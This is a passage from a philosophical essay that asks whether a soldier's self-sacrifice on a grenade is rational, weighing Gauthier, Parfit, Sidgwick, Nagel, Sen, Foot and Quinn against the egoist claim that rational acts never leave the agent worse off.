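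A man might do better by only pretending to be trustworthy. Gauthier answers that people are "translucent", meaning that others can often, but not always, see what they intend. Suppose that men willing to cover a grenade always recognise one another and serve together, and that any pretender they see through ends up in a squad where everybody takes cover. A pretender they accept runs no risk, since the others would cover a grenade for him and he would not cover one for them. A pretender they see through has a risk of 1/2. If they see through him with probability *p*, his risk is *p*/2, compared with 1/8 for a man who is really willing. So he does better to be really willing if the others would detect a pretender more than one time in four.

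That may well be true of men who live together for months. It is less clear for this trait, since nobody sees it until a grenade lands, and a man himself may not know what he would do. If it is true, a self-interested man who could choose to be a constrained maximiser would do so.

So far Gauthier has shown only that it is rational to *have* the disposition. His last step is to claim that the acts that come from a rational disposition are rational too. On the usual self-interest theory, a person should aim at his own good in each act, while on Gauthier's version he should aim at it in choosing his dispositions and then act on them. Stephen Darwall, an American moral philosopher, points out that Gauthier thinks this is the correct theory of rational conduct, not just the one it would benefit people to believe. If Gauthier is right, claim 3 is false as it stands, because a rational act can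 be worse for the agent than some alternative.

### Parfit's reply

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) accepts nearly all of Gauthier's argument up to its last step. He argues that a disposition can be in a person's interest, and rational for him to acquire, but still irrational for him to act on. Parfit has separate objections to the self-interest theory, but here he is arguing only against Gauthier's revision of it.

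Parfit's main example involves two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The victim protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. This is sensible, because the bomber gains nothing by threatening someone he can see won't respond. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier's theory implied that it would be rational for the victim to refuse and die. Gauthier at first accepted this, but most people would think the victim should hand over the coconut.

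In another example, from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber can see that threats are now pointless. Taking the drug is rational. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. In Parfit's version, burning them does no good, since the robber saw him take the drug and knows what it does. Gauthier has to call the burning rational because it comes from an advantageous state. Parfit thinks it is plainly crazy, and that the example just shows how irrationality can sometimes be useful.

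Gauthier also argued that people would do better if they believed his theory than if they believed the usual one. Parfit answers that a useful belief can be false. If a demon rewarded everyone who believed that rational agents must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie, people would benefit from believing this, but it would still be false. Gauthier had himself imagined such a demon and agreed that the beliefs it rewarded would be false.

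Gauthier's reply to David Lewis about nuclear deterrence is more relevant to the soldier. Lewis thought it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it. Gauthier answered that anyone who accepts a policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. Parfit replies that the policy's success depends only on the intention or disposition, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects. Parfit is right about the squad as far as the nearest man's own interest goes. The man's willingness to cover a grenade won him the protection of the other seven, and actually covering it gains him nothing more.

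But for the other seven, his act is more than a side effect, since it saves four of their lives. This may be why Gauthier's theory sounds much more plausible for promises than for threats. The soldier's death saves his comrades, whereas the man who refuses the coconut achieves nothing by dying. If that is what makes the difference, our sympathy for the soldier's act doesn't support a theory on which it is rational because his disposition was good for *him*.

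### When nothing comes afterwards

Parfit's examples led Gauthier to change his theory. He had held that it is rational to act on a disposition if a person acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make his life go better. He later added that the person must still have reason to think it did. The nearest man passes the original test but fails the revised one, at least in the simple version of the story, because he can see that his life would have gone better if he had never been willing to cover a grenade. Parfit suggests an even narrower test, which requires that having the disposition be good for the person at the time he acts, and the nearest man obviously fails that too.

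Someone who loses money by keeping a promise can usually still say that his life has gone better because people trust him, and he has years in which to go on benefiting. A soldier who covers a grenade has only the benefits his character has already brought him. More generally, MacIntosh reports that under the criteria in Gauthier's 1994 article "Assure and Threaten", it is never rational to act on an intention if one expects one's life to go worse than if one had never formed the intention.

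A soldier might pass this test if his squad had already saved his life. Suppose that in March another man covered a grenade that would otherwise have killed four men, including our soldier. In September another grenade lands beside him. If he covers it, he will still have lived six months longer than he would have in a squad whose members took cover. He had to be willing to cover grenades to be in this squad, so his life has gone better because of that willingness. On Gauthier's revised theory, it is rational for him to cover the grenade, even though he will die.

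A recruit who joined in April has not benefited from the squad's bravery in this way. If he is nearest the grenade in September, covering it is irrational for him. So the same act, done for the same reason by two equally brave men, would be rational for one and irrational for the other. That is awkward for anyone hoping to use the theory to show that virtuous acts are never irrational, especially since we might admire the recruit more.

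The verdict on the veteran is doubtful too. Parfit describes a parallel case, in which ignoring threats once saved an islander's life, and asks why he should now die because of it. The veteran has had his six months whatever he does next, and taking cover would give him forty years as well. Many people will still feel that he has something to live up to, because someone died for him in March. But that feeling seems to come from gratitude or fairness, and neither depends on whether he gains overall.

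### A promise, an oath, a drill

Perhaps the men can bind themselves by promising. Gauthier's early article distinguishes two kinds of people who keep promises. Someone he calls prudent but trustworthy will keep an agreement even when he would gain by breaking it, provided that the agreement as a whole is still good for him. Someone who is simply trustworthy will keep it even if it has turned out badly for him. Gauthier imagines that one of his disarming nations unexpectedly invents a perfect missile defence and would now be better off without the pact. Only a simply trustworthy nation would keep disarming.

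In the squad, the agreement is certain to turn out badly for whoever has to keep it. Prudent but trustworthy men would all be glad to make it, but none would cover the grenade. The agreement can work only among men who would keep it even after it stopped benefiting them. So the men need to care about something besides their own advantage, even to cut their own risk from 1/2 to 1/8.

Hobbes would say that the promise was void. In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, another chapter of *Leviathan*, he says that nobody can bind himself not to defend his own body, and that a subject's words of submission do not oblige him to kill himself on command. But while a man who runs from battle out of fear acts dishonourably but not unjustly, one who has enlisted can no longer plead a timid nature and may not run without his captain's permission. Hobbes seems to distinguish accepting a risk of death from agreeing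 to certain death. The squad's pact is hard to classify because it greatly reduces each man's risk when he makes it but means certain death for the man who has to keep it.

Most people will disagree with Hobbes and think the promise counts for something. The other seven have relied on it and would have covered the grenade for him, so he wrongs them if he takes cover. But the promise makes him different from Urmson's soldier, who owes nobody his life. It also gives him a reason to cover the grenade that has little to do with his own good, since his remaining years would probably be worth having even with the guilt and disgrace of a broken oath.

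An army might instead drill men until they covered grenades without thinking. If the drill were effective enough, a soldier might be unable to do anything else. Gauthier once said something similar about Hume's knave, that a person with the right disposition cannot take advantage of the exceptions. Parfit replies that if only a man's own dispositions prevent him from acting otherwise, that may excuse what he does but does not make it rational. Such a drill is like Schelling's drug. A man could sensibly undergo it in order to serve with others who had, and the result could still be a disaster for him if it led to his death.

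More usually, serving together leads men to care about one another. A soldier who covers the grenade because he cares can give as his reason that the others are about to die. Gauthier eventually accepted reasons like this. According to Paul Hurley, who reviewed his collected papers, *Rational Deliberation* (2022), Gauthier came to think it a "dogma" that an individual act is rational only if it maximises what the agent values. He argued instead that people who interact should aim at Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. In *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013), he says that rational people cooperate to bring about an agreed outcome of this sort, instead of each making his best reply to the others.

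Before the grenade lands, a squad of brave men is better for all eight than a squad of cowards. Once it has landed, both outcomes are Pareto-optimal, because covering the grenade is worse for the nearest man and taking cover is worse for the four who would then die. The standard favours the brave act only if we apply it to the agreement made beforehand, and the nearest man can ask why that agreement should still bind him.

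Gauthier has a better answer in his late comparison between morality and friendship. On this account, a true friend treats certain facts about his friend as reasons to act, without weighing each by how it will benefit himself. A friend's danger is itself the reason to help him, and the soldier has that reason whether or not he will survive.

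## Does being rational mean serving one's own interest?

An egoist will deny that a friend's danger gives the soldier that kind of reason. On his view, a man has reason to help his friends only to the extent that helping them is good for him. Claim 3, that an act is rational only if no alternative is better for the agent, rests on this view. Two of the philosophers who did most to advance this idea did not recommend selfishness. One was a bishop, and the other was a utilitarian, who thought that people ought to promote everyone's happiness.

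### In a cool hour

The bishop is Joseph Butler, and his remark about food and stones comes from one of his *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*. In the same sermon he argues that love of our neighbour is no more opposed to self-love than love of art or reputation is. Near the end he concedes that even if virtue consists in pursuing what is right for its own sake, "when we sit down in a cool hour" we cannot justify this or any other pursuit to ourselves until we are convinced that it will make us happy, or at least not go against our happiness.

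Loyalty, anger and pity can drive what a person does while they last. In the cool hour afterwards, he asks whether it was sensible to let them. Someone who gave away his savings in a burst of pity might ask this the next morning. It can seem that the only satisfactory answer would be that he is somehow better off.

But Butler introduces the sentence with the words "Let it be allowed". He had promised at the start to make every possible concession to self-love, and he thought he could safely make this one because he believed that virtue and happiness could never really conflict. God would make sure that good people's lives ended well. The soldier on the grenade expects nothing after death, so he has no such guarantee. Butler also mentions people who "rush upon certain ruin" to save a friend, and he groups them with people who do the same to destroy an enemy, since neither group acts from self-love.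 If God does not make up the loss, the rescuer and the avenger both fail the test of the cool hour for the same reason, which counts against the test at least as much as it counts against the rescuer.

### Sidgwick's two principles

Henry Sidgwick gives a better argument in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. He starts from the fact that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental". Each person is therefore concerned with the quality of their own life in an important sense in which they are not concerned with anyone else's. Sidgwick did not see how anyone could prove that this distinction should not also be fundamental in deciding what it is rational for a person to aim at. Philosophers now call this distinction the separateness of persons. If the soldier dies and four others live, people get more years of life in total, but the soldier loses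 forty years and the 160 years gained all go to the others.

Sidgwick thought that an egoist could resist utilitarianism by claiming only that his own happiness is the rational end *for him*. If he said that it was part of the universal good, he would have to admit that other people's happiness was part of it too. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore thought that the egoist's claim made no sense, because to call something "my good" is to say that it is good for the world that I have it, and if so, everybody ought to promote it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a convincing reply from C. D. Broad, a later Cambridge philosopher, who said that an egoist can agree that equally pleasant experiences are equally good, whoever has them, and still hold that each person is properly concerned only with his own. Most parents think something similar, on a smaller scale, about their own children.

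So egoism is consistent, but its truth does not follow from the separateness of persons. If my life matters to me as nobody else's does, I have a special reason to look after it. Claim 3 is much stronger, because it implies that nothing that happens to anyone else could justify a loss to me.

Sidgwick accepted that it is irrational for a man to sacrifice his own happiness to any other end. But he also found it as certain as any axiom of arithmetic that it was reasonable to do what he believed would most promote universal happiness. Skelton's *Sidgwick's Ethics* describes the resulting "dualism of practical reason" as the thesis that utilitarianism and rational egoism are coordinate but conflicting requirements of rationality. Sidgwick called the conflict "the profoundest problem in Ethics" (quoted in Roberts, *A Fundamental Contradiction in Sidgwick's The Methods of Ethics*).

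Duty and self-interest would not conflict if God rewarded people for promoting the general happiness. Sidgwick wanted such a God to exist, but he could find no intuition that one did, and he noted that a large proportion of human desires are disappointed. Without such a God, he thought, morality could not be made completely rational. In most situations duty and self-interest agree, and reason supports both. Where they really conflict, practical reason is "divided against itself" and no longer motivates us either way, so non-rational impulses have to decide.

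The soldier is this sort of case. By one principle it is irrational for him to throw himself on the grenade, and by the other it is irrational to take cover. Either choice goes against reason, and which he makes depends on whether he feels more love or more fear. Bloomfield, in *Eudaimonia and Practical Rationality*, compares this to being told that it is most rational both to take your umbrella and to leave it at home. He wonders why Sidgwick did not conclude that something had gone wrong with his method.

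If we soften the dualism and say that reason permits either choice, then covering the grenade is rational even though it is worse for the soldier, and claim 3 is false. If we keep the dualism in its harsh form, claim 3 holds, but so does a principle that Sidgwick found just as evident and that rules out taking cover. Either way, an egoist cannot use Sidgwick's argument to show that the soldier was irrational and the man who ran was not.

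### Other people and other times

According to the self-interest theory, a person should care equally about all the parts of his life rather than do whatever he feels like, which is why it is irrational to put off the dentist. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel asked why a person should have this equal concern, and he argued that the explanation also supports concern for other people.

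A man who will need to speak Italian in Italy six weeks from now has a reason to start learning it today, even if he has no present desire to. Nagel explains this by saying that the man has to see the present as one time among others, all equally real. If he agreed that he would need Italian but saw no reason in that to act today, he would be cut off from his own future. Nagel argues that a person must likewise see himself as one person among others, all equally real. If I think that my pain gives me a reason to stop it but that yours gives reasons only to you, I am not fully treating you as real.

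Schmidtz's *Reasons for Altruism* quotes Nagel's remark that altruistic reasons are "parasitic upon self-interested ones". He means that altruists take into account what other people already have reason to care about. Each of the soldier's comrades has an excellent reason to want someone to stop the blast, so on Nagel's view the soldier has a reason to stop it too.

An egoist can accept that other people are real and still say that their pain isn't his. The man going to Italy will himself be unable to order dinner there if he hasn't learned Italian, but the soldier will not feel what happens to his comrades. Nagel later allowed that some reasons belong to particular people. His comparison does not by itself refute egoism, but it gives us reason to ask why differences between people should matter so much when differences between times do not matter at all.

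In *Rationality and time*, the second part of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) challenged the self-interest theory from two sides. A moral theory like Sidgwick's utilitarianism is neutral both between people and between times. Parfit's present-aim theory is neutral in neither respect, since it tells each person to do what would best achieve his aims at the moment of acting. The self-interest theory is neutral between times but not between people. Parfit argued that this middle position is unstable, because an egoist's reply to one of the rival theories supports the other.

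An egoist might try to persuade the soldier to take cover by asking him to think of himself at fifty, with a family and work he loves. The soldier could answer that he isn't fifty, and that he cares about these men now. If the egoist says that the soldier's concerns at fifty will be just as real as his present ones, a moralist can add that the comrades' concerns are just as real too. If the egoist says that the comrades' concerns are not the soldier's own, the soldier can say that his concerns at fifty are not his own *now*.

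The egoist can reply that being the same person just does matter in a way that being at the same time does not, and that he needn't prove it. Adams (1989) defends this reply. Parfit thinks that pain has a rational importance that the smell of eucalyptus lacks, but he gives no argument because he thinks this is obvious. So both sides rely on intuition, and Adams sees no special need for the self-interest theorist to produce an argument.

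Adams is right that Parfit has not caught the egoist in a contradiction. But intuition helps the egoist less than it helped Parfit. Hardly anyone disputes that pain matters more than eucalyptus, whereas many people deny that a man who dies for his friends is making a mistake. Intuition strongly supports caring about one's own future, but it doesn't support caring only about that.

Parfit (1984) favoured a version of the present-aim theory on which some desires are irrational and others may be rationally required. He imagines choosing a painful death that will save several other people. He knows the facts, is thinking clearly, and wants most of all to save them. If he let them die, he would not be haunted by remorse, and the rest of his life would be well worth living. To call this choice irrational, an egoist has to show that wanting to save several lives is less rational than wanting to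 preserve one's own, and it is hard to see how an egoist could show this.

### Can an altruist be consistent?

Some philosophers deny that reason can criticise what a person ultimately wants. Hume said that it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger, or to choose his own "total ruin" to spare a complete stranger the least uneasiness. For Hume, the soldier does nothing irrational. Bloomfield remarks that Hume escapes Sidgwick's contradiction only by leaving practical reason with too little content to contradict itself.

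The coherence theory is slightly more demanding, since it rules out some combinations of preferences. Parfit's example is preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Someone with these preferences has no best option, and he might pay a little for each swap to an option he prefers until he was back where he started, with less money.

The standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty has four main axioms, or rules. A person must be able to compare any two options, and his preferences must not go round in a circle. If he prefers one outcome to another, he must also prefer a gamble on the first to an otherwise identical gamble on the second. And no outcome may be so good that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if someone's preferences obey such rules, we can assign a number,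 called a utility, to each outcome so that he always prefers the option with the highest average utility.

A soldier who ranks his comrades' lives above his own can obey all the axioms. Suppose that his utility is 80 if he dies and the others live, 20 if he lives and four of them die, and 0 if he and the four all die. If his body will certainly stop the blast, covering the grenade gives him 80 and taking cover gives him 20. If it will stop the blast only with probability *p*, covering the grenade gives him an expected utility of 80*p*, so he should do it whenever *p* is more than 1/4. He would be incoherent if he were willing to do it at one chance in three but not at one in two. He would also break the last axiom if he were willing to die for any chance of saving them, however small. The axioms don't otherwise restrict how he ranks these outcomes, so a man who assigned 20 to dying to save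 the others and 80 to living while four of them died would be just as coherent.

These numbers measure what the soldier prefers, not what is good for him. People often miss this because "maximising one's utility" sounds like looking after oneself. Schmidtz points out that someone who is rational in this sense serves his own preferences, but those preferences need not be about himself. He is *Homo economicus*, the selfish calculator of economics textbooks, only if we also assume that he cares about nobody else.

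In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) ran an experiment to test whether real altruists are this orderly. GARP is the generalised axiom of revealed preference. A person who picks one option when he could have had another reveals that he likes the first at least as much as the second. If a chain of such choices shows that he likes A at least as much as B, he should never pick B when he could have had A and something left over. Choices that never break this rule could have come from a single consistent set of preferences.

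Andreoni and Miller recruited 176 economics students. Each divided tokens with an anonymous student in eight problems, or eleven in the last session. A token was worth between one and four points, depending on who ended up with it, so giving was sometimes cheap and sometimes expensive. In one problem, the students had 40 tokens, worth three points each if they kept them and one point each if they passed them on. In another, they had 40 tokens with these values reversed. Each point was worth ten cents, and the experimenters paid out on one problem chosen at random.

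A student would be inconsistent if he passed 36 of the 40 tokens to the other student when keeping is worth three times as much, but only 4 when passing is worth three times as much. The first choice gives him 12 points and the other student 36, and the second gives him 36 and the other student 12. In each problem, he could have produced the split he chose in the other and had 16 tokens left. No single set of preferences, generous or mean, could lead to both choices.

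Only 18 of the 176 students broke any of the axioms, and only three did so by more than a small margin. People choosing at random would usually have failed the test. When Andreoni and Miller simulated such people, 78 per cent broke the axioms over eight problems and 95 per cent over eleven. Most of the students were consistent without being purely selfish. Forty always kept everything, 25 always made the payoffs equal, and 11 gave each token to whoever would get more points for it. Most of the others fell somewhere between these patterns. Eckel (2021), in *Giving according to GARP*, sums up the result by saying that people's gifts respond to price and income much as their shopping does.

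These students were giving away a dollar or two, so the experiment shows little about how consistent people are when their lives are at stake. But it shows that altruism isn't inherently inconsistent. Andreoni and Miller ask whether altruistic behaviour is "self-interested", but they test only whether people's preferences are well ordered. The soldier can be self-interested in that sense too, but claim 3 is about what is better for him.

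Spite can be just as orderly. In the last session, some students received 10 points while another student received 130. Those with 10 could choose what each point was worth. At ten cents a point, they would get $1 and the other student $13. At six cents, they would get 60 cents and the other student $7.80. Andreoni and Miller estimated from choices like these that 23 per cent had preferences that could lead them to give up their own money to leave someone else with less.

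The coherence theory implies that the soldier is rational, but its standard is too weak. It would also count a man as rational if he covered the grenade to save his lunch, provided he cared enough about his lunch. Most people think something is wrong with this man's reasons, however well his preferences fit together, and that the soldier is not like him.

### Sympathy and commitment

In "Rational Fools" (1977), Sen argues that the economists' picture also leaves out commitment, which he distinguishes from sympathy. If knowing that somebody is being tortured makes you sick, you feel sympathy. If it does not make you feel worse off, but you think it wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you have a commitment. Sen adds that commitment can be defined as choosing an act that you believe will leave you worse off than another act open to you, which is almost exactly how philosophers define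 self-sacrifice.

Sen illustrates this with a joke about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. The first is annoyed. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and the first says the small one. The second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since he got it. The second boy would be right if the first had wanted the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoyed seeing his friend eat the large one. But the first boy's annoyance shows that he would have taken the small apple out of politeness, even though it would have left him worse off.

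An economist who saw the first boy take the small apple would say he preferred it. This is harmless if "preferred" just means "chose", but economists usually go on to treat the preference as a guide to his welfare. Sen objected to using a single ranking for a person's choices, interests and values. He said that someone who saw no difference between them might be perfectly consistent and still be "a bit of a fool".

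Sen considered sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because a sympathetic person is pleased by other people's pleasure. Schmidtz disagrees, arguing that whether a preference is egoistic depends on what it is about, not whose it is. He seems right about the soldier who loves his friends, because that soldier's desire is about them. But the soldier who acts from commitment is a more obvious problem for claim 3. He doesn't expect to feel better by acting, and he could adequately explain his choice by saying that the men were about to die.

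### The reasons there are and the reasons he has

That explanation gives what philosophers call a normative reason, a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. It need not be the reason that moves the person to act. Gardiner points out that someone could do what she is justified in doing, but do it because it also happens to be in her interest. A man might cover the grenade to become famous, although the normative reason to cover it is that the others will live.

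Parfit adds that a normative reason is seldom a desire. When I help someone in need, my reason is that he needs help, not that I want to help him. My reason may still depend on my desires. For example, a book on the causes of the First World War may be worth reading only if I want to know them. Philosophers disagree about whether other people's needs give me reasons even if I don't care about those people. The soldier cares a great deal, so both sides can agree that he has a reason.

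If being rational means responding to reasons, a rational person gives each of these reasons the weight it deserves. But he may not know about all of them. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, the fish on your plate contains salmonella. This is a reason not to eat it, but you are not irrational to eat it if you have no way of telling. Similarly, if a grenade rolls silently behind the soldier while he eats lunch, there is a reason for him to act, but it isn't a reason that he *has*.

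Broome, whose main work on this is *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), thinks examples like these show that rationality is not about responding to reasons. Two people whose minds are exactly alike must be equally rational, he argues, but their reasons depend on the world outside their minds. In his view rationality requires coherence, which includes intending to do what you believe you ought to do. He also thinks we have reason to be rational, but admits he cannot prove it.

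The philosophers Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord defend the connection between rationality and reasons. In *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018), Lord says that being rational means responding correctly to the reasons one has. On his account, a person has a reason only if he is in a position to know the relevant fact and knows how to use it as a reason for the act in question. Kiesewetter, in *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017), likewise limits the relevant reasons to those available to the person, which depend on his evidence. On views like these, the fish example doesn't count against that connection.

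Kiesewetter's strongest argument explains why incoherence is a fault. Suppose the soldier believes he ought to warn the others but does not intend to. If his evidence supports the belief, he has enough reason to intend to warn them, and he is failing to respond to it. If his evidence does not support the belief, he should not have it. Either way he is making a mistake, though we may not know which one. Broome, by contrast, has to treat coherence as something that matters in its own right.

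The two sides disagree about a soldier who is wrong about the facts. Suppose the grenade is a dummy, but the soldier believes it is live and throws himself on it. He survives with a bruised rib. The verdicts on him and on Urmson's soldier under each standard are as follows.

| Standard of rationality | The grenade is live | He wrongly believes that it is live |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, by actual results | Irrational | Could pass, by luck |
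| Self-interest, by what he expects | Irrational | Irrational |
| Sidgwick's two principles | Irrational whatever he does | The same, given what he believes |
| Coherence | Rational, if he cares most about saving the others | The same |
| The reasons there are | Rational, if their lives are reason enough | Irrational, since nobody was in danger |
| The reasons he has | Rational, if their lives are reason enough | The same, if his evidence was good |

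The man on the dummy grenade could pass the test in claim 3 as it stands, because he may well be better off for what he did. He has lost nothing but some comfort, and the others will admire him for the rest of his life. It would be absurd to call him rational for this reason and Urmson's soldier irrational, when both men saw and did the same thing. An egoist should therefore judge acts by what the agent had reason to expect. By the same argument, we should not judge the man on the dummy by reasons he could not have known about.

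But his evidence matters. If the squad was practising with live grenades and he saw the pin come out, he had every reason to think that the others were about to die. Suppose instead that the instructor had just told everyone they would be using dummies that morning, and the soldier had not been listening. His belief, his concern for the others and his act still fit together, so he has made no mistake of coherence. On Lord's or Kiesewetter's view he has made a mistake, because he was in a position to know that nobody was in danger. This seems the better verdict, because although he was brave and we would admire him for it, he carelessly failed to respond to something he had been told.

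### A sore throat

An egoist can accept everything in this account of rationality except the assumption that other people's lives are reasons. He can say that only considerations about the agent's own good count in favour of an act. If he is right, the soldier responds badly to his reasons, and claim 3 is true. So reason-responsiveness is not enough to refute claim 3, because we also need to know what the reasons are.

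Suppose the sacrifice were much smaller. A man with a sore throat sees a grenade roll towards some recruits who have their backs to it. He doesn't know them and will never see them again. He could save them by shouting, which would hurt for a minute. If he stayed silent, nobody would ever find out that he could have warned them, and he is so forgetful that the memory would trouble him less than the shout. If claim 3 is true, shouting would be irrational for him.

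It is very hard to believe that the man with the sore throat should keep quiet. The egoist cannot reply that decent behaviour serves the man's interest in the long run, because here it does not, and claim 3 allows no exceptions. He can still insist, without contradicting himself, that the man should keep quiet. Some egoists would also object to using our judgements about decent conduct to test a theory of rationality. But the separateness of persons does not help the egoist much, since the man knows that the recruits' lives are not his own and has reason to shout anyway.

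Most people drawn to egoism would probably weaken the claim at this point and say that it is irrational only to accept a *great* loss for the sake of others. This view is more sensible, but it is no longer claim 3. Someone who holds it agrees that other people's lives can make it rational to do what is worse for oneself, and disagrees with the soldier only about how great a loss those lives can justify.

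## Can virtue set the standard for what is rational?

The sore-throat argument rejects a theory of rationality on the basis of a judgement about how a man should behave. An egoist may think this is backwards, because we have to settle what rationality is before we can say whether acting well is rational. If the soldier's act doesn't meet that standard, the egoist would conclude that the soldier was irrational. Several philosophers have argued instead that any theory on which he was irrational is a bad theory.

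### An improper question

H. A. Prichard, who taught philosophy at Oxford, thought it a mistake to make morality pass a test of this kind. In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), he describes how the demand arises. People grow up feeling that they ought to keep promises and pay debts. Then they notice how often this keeps them from something they want, and they ask whether there is really any reason to do it. Moral philosophers try to supply a reason, and many, from Plato onwards, have answered that doing right will make us happy.

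Prichard objects that this answers a different question. Suppose a man wonders why he should keep a promise at a loss to himself, and a philosopher convinces him that keeping it will make him happier. He will now want to keep it, but he has learned nothing about whether he ought to, which is what he asked. According to Hurka's *Underivative Duty* (2010), Prichard thought that the only possible answer to "Why ought I to do what I morally ought to do?" is "Because you morally ought to." If someone asks why he should hand over a sum of money, we can remind him that he borrowed it, and once he remembers, there is nothing left to prove.

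Prichard compares the doubt to wondering whether 7 × 4 really is 28. A general theory of knowledge won't help, and the only way to settle it is to do the multiplication again. Likewise, someone who doubts whether he ought to pay his debts has to owe one, or vividly imagine owing one, and see what he thinks.

According to *Glaucon's Challenge, Rational Egoism and Ordinary Morality* (Brown, 2012), Prichard returned to the subject in his 1928 inaugural lecture, where he said that Plato was far from alone in assuming that a right action must be good for the agent. He replied that anyone who ties duty to interest in this way must conclude that our only duty is to do what is to our advantage (Prichard, 2002). *Prichard vs. Plato* defends Plato against the charge of replacing duty with interest, and the defence is plausible because Socrates says that justice is good for its own sake as well as for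 its results.

Prichard's argument defends duties, but Urmson's soldier has no duty to cover the grenade, so nobody can tell him to do it "because you ought to". Prichard also distinguishes between acting from duty and acting virtuously. He thinks that a courageous man masters his terror because he is ashamed of it, and that nobody can have a duty to act from a particular desire. A man may have a duty to walk along the edge of a precipice to fetch a doctor for his family, but if he goes because it is his duty, Prichard says, his act is not strictly courageous. Even someone who agrees that he ought to fetch the doctor can ask whether going would be stupid, and Foot once thought it might be.

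### Villains and bad manners

By 1972 Foot had given up trying to show that being just serves a person's own interests. Moral rules sound as though they apply to everyone. If I say that you should buy a ticket to New York and then learn that you don't want to go there, I take it back. But if I say that you shouldn't lie, I don't take it back when I learn that you want to. Kant called instructions like the one about the ticket hypothetical imperatives. He thought moral requirements were categorical, meaning that they hold whatever a person's purposes are.

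The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Foot's reply that rules of etiquette sound categorical too. "Don't make personal remarks" doesn't mean "Don't make them if you want people to think you polite." Yet Foot took it as plain that a man who cares nothing for manners may have no reason to obey the rule. Similarly, she thought that a man who cares nothing for morality is wicked but may have no reason to behave better.

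This denies claim 2, that a virtuous act is never irrational. In *Rationality and Goodness*, Foot says she had even denied that acts required by justice are rational when prudence and desire both oppose them. On her view, it is easier to count the soldier's act as rational than the farm boy's, since the soldier wants his comrades to live. She stressed that people can care about the suffering of others without any thought of duty, and someone who does care has a reason to help.

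But Foot did not treat self-interest like etiquette, because she still held that everyone has reason to look after himself, whether he wants to or not. So the soldier's reason to take cover would survive any change in his desires, while his reason to save the others would disappear if he woke up indifferent to them. It is hard to see why prudence should be special in this way, and Foot later found the best argument against it. When Voorhoeve interviewed her in 2002, she asked him about a young man who smokes and says he doesn't care about getting lung cancer in twenty years. Voorhoeve first said it depended on whether the young man was consistent. Foot then supposed that he cares about being well dressed at forty but not about being healthy at forty. Voorhoeve admitted that he might want to say this man was failing to recognise something he should.

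Foot's challenge was to find a basis for rationality that makes it irrational to ignore one's own future but allows one to ignore justice and other people's needs. If reasons depend on what a person cares about, a smoker who doesn't care about his health may have no reason to stop. If they don't, the harm to his lungs can give him a reason, but other people's needs can give him reasons too. The same challenge counts against the position Foot herself held in 1972.

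### Two theories and the farm boy

The farm boy from the Sudetenland could have saved his life, and probably gained other rewards, by joining the SS. He chose to hang, and wrote that he and his friend would "rather die than stain our consciences". Foot argues that neither of the usual theories of rationality can explain why his choice was rational.

On a desire theory, a rational act is one that serves the agent's present desires. The boy said he would rather die, so his choice may seem clearly rational. Foot replies that this either makes every actual choice automatically rational or unrealistically supposes that he no longer wanted to live or feared hanging. Her reply is a little hasty. A theorist who requires a person's preferences to fit together doesn't count every choice as rational, and a boy can dread hanging and still prefer it, on the whole, to murdering people. The more serious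 problem is that the theory also counts as rational a neighbour who preferred to live, signed up and did what the SS did, provided his preferences fit together.

According to a prudential theory, the rational choice for the boy was whatever would have been best for him over his life. Its defenders can point to the remorse he would have felt and the innocent pleasures he could no longer have enjoyed. Foot grants that these losses are real, but she detects special pleading, because people tend to assume that the losses must be large enough, when whether they are is a question of fact. In *Rationality and the Human Good*, Quinn (1992) repeats her example of Gustav Wagner, the deputy commander of a Nazi death camp. When he was caught at 68, Wagner said that whatever happened he would not be the real loser, and that he had thoroughly enjoyed Brazil and hadn't thought about the past.

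In *Natural Goodness* (2001) Foot had looked for a sense in which such people do not give up their happiness. She discussed the Letter-Writers, a group she partly invented from the same collection of letters by condemned opponents of the Nazis. They longed to go home to their families but could do so only by giving in, and she suggested that they would not have counted what they got that way as happiness. In her interview with Voorhoeve, she supported this use of "happiness" with the example of Frederick and Rosemary West, an English couple who abused and murdered children. If someone had made it possible for the Wests to go on enjoying themselves, she said, we surely wouldn't say that he had benefited them.

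Perhaps we wouldn't, but this doesn't help with Urmson's soldier. The Letter-Writers could have gone home only by collaborating, whereas he could have gone home by taking cover, and nothing he enjoyed afterwards would have come from doing evil. Quinn notes that most of us think even someone who saves his life by doing something shameful can, with sincere regret, good works and time, make that life worth having again. So the farm boy probably did lose something by refusing, and a defence of his choice has to allow for that.

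### Rationality as a master virtue

In a 1994 essay, Foot proposed to "turn this problem on its head". She argued that if justice is part of being a good human being, then a theory of rationality based on desire or self-interest is deficient when it makes just acts irrational. She took the idea from her friend Warren Quinn, an American philosopher, who had asked why we should care so much about being rational if a perfectly rational person might do something despicable.

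By "reason" Quinn means a power that people have, and by "rationality" the excellence of that power. So rationality is a virtue in the broad sense, as good sight is an excellence of the eyes. He directs his argument against what he calls neo-Humean theories, on which the goal of practical reason is to satisfy a person's desires as far as possible, once we have corrected them for false information and wishful thinking. Cázares Blanco (2016), in *Las concepciones neo-humeanas de la racionalidad práctica*, reconstructs the argument in order to criticise it. In a slightly different arrangement, it goes like this:

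1. On a neo-Humean theory, being rational consists only in choosing the best means to satisfy one's desires, however shameful the desires or the means.
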